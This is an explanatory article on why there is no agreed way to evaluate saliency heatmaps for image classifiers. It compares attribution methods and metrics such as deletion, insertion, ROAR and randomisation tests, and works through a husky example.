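# Why there is no agreed framework for evaluating saliency heatmaps against human understanding

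## Saliency heatmaps and the ways they can be judged

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image that shows how important each part of the image was to a neural network's output. The network is usually a classifier, which takes a photograph and gives a score to every class it learned in training, such as "husky" or "tiger cat". Those scores depend on millions of learned weights, and nobody can work out the reasons for a score by looking at the weights directly. An algorithm called an attribution method assigns an importance value to each pixel or region, and the heatmap displays these values as colours, often warm for high importance and cold for low.

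Developers use heatmaps to look for faults in a model, and people who work with a model's output, for instance in medical imaging, use them to decide when to rely on that output. The heatmaps have many names. Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells (2022), in *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation*, list relevance maps, attribution maps, saliency maps, sensitivity maps and activation heatmaps, and add that "saliency" sometimes means one gradient-based method and sometimes the heatmap itself.

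Many attribution methods exist, and they can produce quite different heatmaps for the same photograph and network. The field has not settled on a standard for choosing between them. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, trace this to disagreement about what a heatmap is for, which leaves it unclear whether a heatmap should be true to the model, useful to the viewer or close to human reasoning.

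### How three methods make a heatmap

Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation are among the best-known saliency methods, with about 23,500, 23,000 and 6,000 Google Scholar citations respectively in April 2025 (Kares, Speith et al., 2025, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*). Each computes a different quantity, so there is little reason to expect them to produce the same heatmap.

Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image in layer after layer. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to things like object parts while the grid still keeps the layout of the image. For a class $c$ they compute

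$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $y^c$ is the network's raw score for the class, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The derivative measures how much the class score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. Averaging over the grid gives one weight, $\alpha_k^c$, for the whole feature map. The second formula multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. Suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears and has weight 0.5, and another responds to water and has weight −0.2. A cell where the two maps have values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where they have values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes 0 and leaves the cell without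 colour.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of a class. They also report that without it the heatmaps sometimes spread beyond the target class and located objects less well. This second reason concerns how well the heatmap matches the object a person would point at, so the design of this one method already reflects two standards. The resulting grid has 14 × 14 cells in the networks they used, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels across on a photograph 224 pixels wide, and the heatmap looks like a soft blob when stretched to full size.

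Guided Backpropagation produces a heatmap with a value for each pixel. It starts from the ordinary gradient, which measures how much a chosen unit's output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Computing the gradient means passing a signal backwards through the network, including the ReLU units at each layer, which on the forward pass kept positive values and turned negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at any unit whose input was negative on the forward pass. An older technique, the deconvolutional network, ignores the forward pass and stops the signal wherever it is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) applied both rules, so that only positive signals through active units remain. The resulting heatmap shows in fine detail the features that increase the chosen unit's output.

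Guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues point out. They built it to visualise what the upper layers of a network had learned, rather than to explain the network's decisions. The advantage they claimed for it was sharper, cleaner pictures, which do not necessarily explain a decision better.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the network's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. For an image, a segmentation algorithm first cuts the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the picture with random sets of superpixels greyed out, and runs every copy through the classifier. Last, it fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels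 were present:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for an altered copy $z$, $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that shows which superpixels $z$ keeps, and $g$ is the linear model. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, which is why the method is called "local", and $\Omega(g)$ limits how many superpixels the explanation may include. The fitted coefficients of $g$ are the importance values.

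Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that greying out patches will not reveal why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the sepia is in every patch. The outlines in a LIME heatmap come from the segmentation algorithm, not from the network. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the effects of the choice of segmentation algorithm for images of documents.

The outputs look very different. In a photograph of a cat and a dog used by Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM puts a blob on the cat for the class "tiger cat" and on the dog for "boxer". Guided Backpropagation shows fine detail, mostly edges, but its pictures for the two classes are nearly identical. LIME's output is closer to a cut-out. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on a photograph that Google's Inception network scored 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. For each class,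 they kept only the superpixels that supported it and greyed out the rest. The guitar was acoustic, but the superpixels kept for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which made the error look reasonable.

A heatmap's appearance is a poor guide to how informative it is. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers heatmaps made from photographs containing two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each heatmap depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53.33% with the deconvolutional method, although Selvaraju and colleagues considered Guided Backpropagation more pleasing to look at. Multiplying Guided Backpropagation pixel by pixel with Grad-CAM produced heatmaps that were both sharp and specific to a class, and raised accuracy to 61.23%, which is still modest for a choice between two categories.

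### Why there is no answer key

To settle which heatmap is right, an evaluator would want a record, made independently of any attribution method, of which pixels the network used. Nobody has such a record for real photographs. A developer can log every weight and intermediate value, but these run to millions of numbers, and each pixel affects the output through a great many of them at once. Reducing them to one importance value per pixel is the step on which attribution methods differ.

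Human annotations cannot establish whether a heatmap is correct. A radiologist can outline the tumour in an X-ray, but the outline doesn't show whether the network used the tumour to classify the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical training set in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and the network learns to classify by the cross. A correct heatmap would highlight the cross, but a user who expected to see the tumour highlighted would rate it poorly. Writing about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the general point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that if people understood a model well enough to grade an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation.

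Domeniconi and colleagues partly got round this by building a dataset in which only certain pixels can matter. They pasted circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and used the same range of backgrounds for all six shapes so that the background gives no clue to the class. Networks trained on these images reach about 99% accuracy, which they could hardly do without using the shapes. But the dataset marks the whole shape as relevant, and a network might well tell a triangle from a circle by one corner. The problem is much worse in natural photographs, where a species of bird may appear only against trees, which makes the trees evidence too.

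Ribeiro and colleagues controlled the model instead of the data, training text classifiers that could use at most ten features for any product review. They therefore knew which words counted, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is decent evidence about LIME on small text models, but not much can be concluded from it about deep image networks, where nobody can list the features that count. In place of such a list, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of the image, measured how much the score changed, and used the result as the reference. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with this reference and Guided Backpropagation 0.168. Both figures are low, and the reference is itself another attribution method.

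### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Saliency heatmaps have no answer key to be checked against, and Mohamed and colleagues found that researchers also disagree about what a heatmap should show. Some want it only to highlight the regions that contributed to the output, while others judge it by whether it covers the entire object. If a network recognises a bird by its beak, a heatmap of the beak alone meets the first standard but falls far short of the second. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the difference with semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel in an image to a class. Segmentation covers the object very well but does not reveal which parts of it mattered, so in their view it cannot justify a decision.

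Part of the disagreement comes from using "good" for several qualities. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately a heatmap reflects what the model used, whatever people think of it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, uses a demanding definition, under which the heatmap should pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Plausibility is how well a heatmap fits what people expect or find convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Utility is how much a heatmap improves people's performance on a task.

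A heatmap can have any of these qualities without the others. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about plausibility without faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may then be the worst outcome, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

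A heatmap can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words in the input when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the heatmaps that look sensible and distrust the silly ones, and they get better at telling good predictions from bad, even though the highlights misrepresent what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg admit the case is extreme but argue that any correlation between how convincing an explanation looks and how often the model is right will improve users' performance in the same way, so a gain on a task doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful.

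The opposite failure is an explanation that is faithful but unhelpful. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation could be the complete description of the model, which no one could understand for a deep network. They conclude that faithfulness and ease of interpretation usually trade off against each other. Ribeiro and colleagues accept a similar trade-off when they require LIME to be faithful only near one input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is out of reach because every explanation simplifies, so researchers should report how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

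### Families of measures and levels of evaluation

Kares and colleagues sort existing measures into three families. Mathematical metrics are scored without participants. Questionnaires record how people feel about a heatmap, mainly their trust and satisfaction. In one questionnaire that Kares and colleagues used, people rated their agreement with statements such as "the saliency maps are useful to evaluate the classifier" from 1 to 5. Task performance measures what people can do with a heatmap. In a common form, the simulation task, people predict the model's output or its accuracy from its explanations.

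The families correspond only loosely to the qualities above. Deletion scores track the model's output as pixels disappear in the order the heatmap ranks them, and randomisation tests check that a heatmap changes when someone scrambles the model's learned weights or training labels. Both are mathematical and are meant to measure faithfulness. Localisation metrics are also mathematical, but they score how much of a heatmap falls on a region that people have marked, so they are closer to measuring plausibility. Other metrics measure how concentrated a heatmap is, or how steady it stays when the image changes slightly, and a heatmap could do well on both while being wrong about the model. The questionnaire item about usefulness measures whether people believe the heatmaps help them, but only a task can show whether the heatmaps do help.

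Metrics appeal to researchers because they can be run on thousands of images and many models, whereas studies with people are slow, expensive and subject to the participants' own biases. Some researchers therefore hope that metrics could partly replace user studies, but someone would first have to show that metric scores correspond to the results of those studies.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) focus mainly on that link in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, where they sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. They are writing about interpretable models in general, not heatmaps in particular.

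- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses. The measure is the quality of the end result, such as how many errors the doctors catch, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want a comparison with explanations that people wrote.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
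- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation uses no people at all, only a formal stand-in for quality.

A single level of evaluation can include more than one of the families that Kares and colleagues describe. Choosing the better of two explanations and predicting the model's output are both human-grounded tasks, but the first mostly measures plausibility and the second measures utility. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. By that reasoning, a heatmap metric should be validated in some experiment with people before a high score is taken as evidence that a heatmap helps users.

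Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, would exclude human judgement, human labels and user performance from any test of faithfulness, because people's expectations influence all of these. The two positions are compatible in principle, since Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand, while Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether the explanation is true. But a researcher with a new attribution method and a limited budget has to decide which evidence to collect first, and the two papers differ on this.

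### The husky example

Suppose a classifier that detects huskies is given a photograph of a dog in the snow. Suppose also that we know how much each part of the image contributes to the "husky" score, which we usually don't. The snow contributes 0.6 of the score, the dog's ears 0.3 and its fur 0.1. Map A shows these weights, with the snow brightest, the ears dimmer and the fur faint. Map B highlights only the dog, with the ears brightest, and leaves the snow blank.

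The numbers are a simplification in which snow, ears and fur make separate contributions that add up to a score. Jacovi and Goldberg find that heatmap explanations generally rely on this assumption, which they decline to endorse. In a real network, the ears might count for more when there is snow around them.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all taken a machine learning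 course and the classifier was deliberately flawed, so the result shows how a heatmap can help trained viewers when a model has an obvious fault.

Those students needed something like map A, because map B would have hidden the snow from them. But map B is close to what many people would draw to explain what makes the dog a husky, and it ranks ears above fur, as the model does. It would help someone learning to recognise the breed more than a picture of bright snow would, and an annotator who had outlined the dog would score it higher than map A.

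## Judging a heatmap against the model

Map A is the better of the two husky maps if a heatmap is meant to show what the model used. The way to check a heatmap's accuracy is to run the model, and there is a good case for keeping people out of the check. People can find an inaccurate heatmap convincing, and, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, they have no independent knowledge of the model's reasoning to correct it with.

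The case for judging a heatmap against the model is stronger when the prediction is mistaken. A developer often wants an explanation because the model got something wrong, but human labels record what the model should have done. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of sheep in which a network also detects a cow. Their heatmap for "cow" highlights the black sheep, perhaps because the training images contained few black sheep. The photograph contains no cow, so an annotator could not have outlined one to compare with the heatmap.

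Human labels can also mislead when the model's prediction is correct, as with the cross on the X-rays. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about a network that recognises a car partly by the road under it. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from handwritten digits. A 3 differs from an 8 partly by the missing stroke on the left, but few people would mark that blank area as part of the digit.

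### Deletion, insertion and the perturbation curve

If a heatmap claims that a region matters, hiding the region should change the model's output. Samek and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for colour images. The heatmap ranks the locations in an image $x$ from most to least important, $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$. A function $g$ destroys the image content around one location, and the evaluator applies it down the list:

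$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big).$$

After each step the evaluator records $f(x^{(k)})$, the score that the network gives to the class. A good ranking reaches the important regions first, so the score should collapse early. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop in score along the way:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle.$$

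The angle brackets stand for an average over all the test images, and a higher AOPC is better.

Samek and colleagues used a $g$ that replaced a square of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours. They destroyed 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They compared three methods with a random ordering, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three. Deconvolution came second. Heatmaps made from plain gradients came last, and on one dataset they did worse than the random ordering. All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, but they argue that nothing in the test favours it.

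AOPC also rose as a network improved during training, so the score depends on the network as well as the heatmap. It is most useful for comparing heatmaps of the same network.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two scores now known as deletion and insertion. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, a few at a time in the heatmap's order, until nothing of the image is left. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. With $n$ equal steps and straight lines between the points, this is

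$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2},$$

and lower is better. Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the heatmap's order. The same formula gives the area, but now the probability should rise early, so higher is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported these scores for a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

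| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE was introduced in the same paper as the deletion score. It blacks out random parts of the image thousands of times, records the class probability each time, and averages the masks with those probabilities as weights. This is close to what the deletion score measures, so RISE's lead on that score is not very surprising.

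The husky example has three regions. Map A ranks snow first, then ears, then fur. Removing them in that order takes the score from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The average heights of the three steps are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so the area under the curve is their mean, 0.33. Map B ranks ears first, then fur, then snow, which takes the score from 1.0 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0. The average heights are 0.85, 0.65 and 0.3, and the area is 0.60. A lower area is better, so map A does better on this measure. It also does better on AOPC (0.63 against 0.43) and insertion (0.67 against 0.40), where higher is better.

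Map A would win by the same margin if it showed the snow at 0.4, the ears at 0.35 and the fur at 0.25. All three scores use only the order of the regions, so they cannot detect wrong proportions in a heatmap that has the right order.

### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image unchanged and damaged the model. If an attribution method explains what a network has learned, its heatmaps should change when that learning is removed.

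Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until the whole network was random. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others as trained. After each change they compared the new heatmap with the original. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans. If a heatmap stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

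They report that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps pixel by pixel. The heatmaps from both failing methods hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Selvaraju and colleagues' crowd workers had done best with Guided Grad-CAM, so a heatmap can be comparatively easy for people to read and still depend very little on what the model has learned.

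Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images, so the picture itself is visible in the heatmap. A bird's outline was still visible in its heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. The randomised heatmap still correlated with the original when they ignored the signs of the values, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

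The heatmaps that failed looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that finds sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why this can happen in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. Uniform areas all produce the same pattern of activity and edges produce a different one, so the edges stand out even if the weights are random. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as the reason the model answered "bird".

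These results made a strong impression, but later work has disputed how much they prove about particular methods. The dispute stems partly from the original figures. On the ImageNet network, Grad-CAM's heatmaps scored near the top on one measure of visual similarity after randomisation, as did those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues still counted Grad-CAM as a pass, but *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) cites its high similarity as a possibly severe problem.

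Another dispute concerns the images used in the weight test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on them. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a heatmap of almost any network may trace that object. The paper therefore used images with two things in them, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks, and the paper concluded that the test no longer gave a reason to prefer one over the other. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method under comparison passed on a simple synthetic dataset, which suggests that the test is easier to pass on simple data.

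*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that how the weights are scrambled may also matter, though Adebayo and colleagues had found the same results with two kinds of random weights. The 2021 paper did confirm that the methods that leave gradients unmodified as they pass back through the network all responded to randomisation.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The heatmaps changed greatly as the weights became random, and the paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test cannot establish that, because an algorithm that used the weights to generate meaningless noise would also pass. Its output would change whenever the weights did. Passing is therefore only a minimum requirement,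 though failing is a good reason to distrust a method for debugging, at least on the kind of data tested. Adebayo and colleagues themselves hoped for more rigorous evaluation of new methods and did not present their results as a verdict on existing ones.

### Images the network never saw

A photograph with a hundred squares of random colours in it is unlike anything in the training set, so the score may fall because evidence was removed or just because the picture is strange. In an example Petsiuk and colleagues give for insertion, an evaluator restores pixels onto a plain canvas. If the pixels happen to form an oval, the network may classify it as a balloon.

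The usual reply is to retrain the network on the damaged images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposed this under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes a heatmap for every image in the dataset, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with a constant value, and trains a new network on the damaged images, then repeats the process for larger and larger shares. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. On artificial data whose informative features were known, accuracy stayed level until the evaluator began removing those features.

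ROAR takes a lot of computation because Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method and every share of pixels, to control for chance. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. For that reason, it used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, instead of ImageNet.

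In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) removed up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP, and the retrained networks were as accurate as before. Grad-CAM was among the methods that did well. But the paper suggests that smooth heatmaps may have had an advantage, because blurring the heatmaps from its own method improved their result to about the level of Grad-CAM's. A network can probably guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours more easily than a whole missing patch, so ROAR may partly reward a heatmap for being blurry.

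Retraining also lets the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) observes. If removing the pixels highlighted in heatmaps of huskies leaves dog-shaped holes, the retrained network can identify the class from the shape of the hole.

A more basic problem is that ROAR no longer tests the model that the heatmap was meant to explain. Take the classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, which told wolves from huskies by the snow. If someone painted over the snow in every photograph and trained a new network, it might well learn to use the animals and stay accurate. ROAR would then count the snow as unimportant, although the original classifier relied on it, and a heatmap like map A would score lower for correctly highlighting it. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR is more a measure of how well a method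 finds the key features of a dataset, whereas AOPC concerns one particular model. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

ROAR therefore avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but it serves a different purpose, which is to show a researcher which pixels are informative about the class. Deletion, even with its strange images, is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release a particular husky classifier.

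### The choice of fill

Computing a deletion score requires replacing the removed pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can change which map wins. Suppose the removed regions of the husky image are filled with white. The network may still respond to a white patch where the snow was as if it were snow, so assume that region keeps its contribution of 0.6. Removing regions in map A's order now gives scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, an area of 0.83. Map B's order gives 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, an area of 0.70. Map B wins because its area is smaller, even though the network and the heatmaps are the same as before.

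Petsiuk and colleagues discuss several fills and choose a different one for each score. They use blur for insertion because it avoids sharp edges that could pass for an object. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred region contained. These reasons are sensible, and they apply the same fills to every method. But the comparison is still unfair if the fill happens to suit one heatmap, as white suits map B.

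Samek and colleagues preferred random colours because they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. They count a region as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. In the husky example, random colours would have avoided the problem with white, since coloured noise doesn't look like snow. But coloured noise is also unlike anything else in the training set, so the objection about unfamiliar images applies again.

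### How reliable the metrics are

An evaluator who picks an attribution method by its average score on some test images hopes that the method will also do well on the next image. Tomsett and colleagues checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) with a technique from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. Psychologists often have no answer key either, but they can at least check whether several raters agree. Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods according to a metric. They measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

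$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that they observed among the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance. An alpha of 1 means that all the images produce the same ranking, and 0 means that they agree no more than random rankings would.

Researchers often consider an alpha below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found for any metric was 0.48, for a version of AOPC that replaced removed pixels with a mean value, with an edge detector among the methods ranked. They concluded that the metrics would not rank heatmaps consistently on new images. The choice of fill affected this agreement between images much more than it affected whether different attribution methods scored poorly on the same images.

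Low agreement is a serious problem for anyone trying to choose a best method, but it doesn't necessarily mean the metric is faulty. The most faithful method might really differ from image to image. A low alpha could reflect either this variation or noise in the metric. In both cases, an average over many images is weak evidence about the particular heatmap a user is looking at.

Later researchers tried to raise the agreement. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) kept the statistic and proposed training the classifier differently. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied psychometric tests to a different kind of metric that they built on earlier work. They joined two photographs from the class under study and two from other classes into a two-by-two mosaic. The evidence for "tabby cat" should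 lie in the photographs of tabby cats, so the positive values in a heatmap for that class should fall there. Their simplest score, precision, is the share of positive importance that falls on photographs of the class under study.

Precision was fairly reliable for ResNet50, with an alpha of 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all the ImageNet classes. It was less reliable for VGG11, a smaller network, where alpha stayed below 0.6. A metric can also be consistent without measuring the right thing. Fresz and colleagues admit that a method could get a perfect score by putting all its importance on a single pixel, which would give the viewer no useful information. Their scores usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them.

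A low score also doesn't show whether the explanation is poor, or the explanation is good but the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Fresz and colleagues therefore insist on reading the scores together with the model's accuracy. For ImageNet they recommend LRP and SHAP, a family of methods that use a rule from game theory to share out credit, but they find clear weaknesses in both.

### Synthetic images with known answers

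Because heatmaps have no answer key, Tjoa and Guan tried generating one along with the images. Their program draws simplified cells of nine types, some round and some rectangular, with features such as a bar, a plus sign, a coloured border or a number of tails. A tenth class contains no cell. For each image the program also draws the correct heatmap, in which the features that distinguish the type have the value 0.9, the rest of the cell 0.4 and the background 0.

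They trained three kinds of network on these images, all with at least 95% accuracy, and compared eight attribution methods, including plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. They sorted each heatmap's values into bands and counted a pixel as a hit only if the heatmap and the key placed it in the same band. Then they calculated precision, the share of marked pixels that were right, and recall, which here falls when a heatmap leaves relevant pixels blank.

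The methods did badly. Recall was generally low because many heatmaps marked only the edges of the cells. When Tjoa and Guan varied the thresholds between the bands, most methods stayed in the region that researchers traditionally consider poor, where extra hits come with many false alarms. Plain gradients, applied to the AlexNet network, had the highest recall but also marked a halo around the cell. Deconvolution produced a grid of spots unrelated to the cell. Some methods gave negative values to features that the key marks as important, which would normally mean those features counted against the answer.

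This does not prove that the heatmaps were unfaithful, because the answer key has the same gap as the one in Domeniconi and colleagues' dataset of pasted shapes. If a network recognises a rectangular cell by the edge of its border alone, a faithful heatmap would leave the inside empty. The key also cannot mark something that is missing. A plain round cell differs from a round cell with a bar only in lacking the bar, yet the key marks the plain cell's border as its distinguishing feature. Tjoa and Guan concede that they drew the key according to human judgement and that there may be no single unambiguous way to draw it.

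The isolated spots are harder to justify, because they generally still appeared in regular patterns in images with no cell, where it is difficult to see what they could correspond to. Synthetic data seems better for exposing this sort of artefact than for ranking methods that all highlight some part of the cell.

### Rival definitions of faithfulness

Deletion and insertion can favour different methods even on ordinary photographs with a fixed network. They agreed in the table from Petsiuk and colleagues, but *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) also reports both on ImageNet, and its results differ by metric. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, compared with 0.28 for LRP. LRP shared the best deletion score, 0.014, compared with 0.044 for RISE.

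Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer an explanation. They analyse tests of explanations in general, not only of heatmaps, and two of the criteria they discuss come from work on text and closely resemble deletion and insertion. Let $s$ be the model's score, $x$ the input and $R$ the set of features that an explanation selects. Then

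$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone}).$$

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model's prediction depends on the selected features, and a low sufficiency score, because those features alone are enough to produce it.

A change to the husky example shows how comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.5 if it finds snow, ears or both, and fur doubles that score but adds nothing by itself. The full photograph scores 1.0. If an explanation selects the snow, comprehensiveness is 0 because the score is still 1.0 without the snow, and sufficiency is 0.5 because the snow alone scores 0.5. If an explanation selects the fur, comprehensiveness is 0.5 because the score drops to 0.5 without the fur, and sufficiency is 1 because the fur alone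 scores 0. The fur is therefore better on comprehensiveness, and the snow is better on sufficiency, where lower is better. Both results are correct about the model, since removing the fur lowers the score more than removing the snow, but the snow scores higher on its own.

A third criterion that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, infidelity, accounts for the size of the heatmap's values. It changes the input in many ways, uses the values to predict how much the model's score will change each time, and averages the squared errors. In the original husky example, map A's values exactly predict the effect of removing each region, so its error is zero. The version with values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, which scored the same as map A on deletion, has an average squared error of about 0.02.

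Shanklin and colleagues regard "accurately represents the model" as an incomplete instruction, so they do not see such conflicts mainly as measurement errors. An evaluator still has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. On this view, there may never be one correct faithfulness score, and a researcher who reports a deletion score should say why deletion fits the purpose. Current practice does not yet reflect this. In *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) list AOPC, deletion and insertion among the measures in use and find that none is an absolute standard.

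The purpose does not always settle the choice either. Shanklin and colleagues applied their approach to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected loan applicants. The law requires each notice to give the principal reasons for the decision, so the setting is much more definite than that of a typical heatmap. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and found that the rules and purposes of the notice supported some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

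## Judging a heatmap against what people mark or look at

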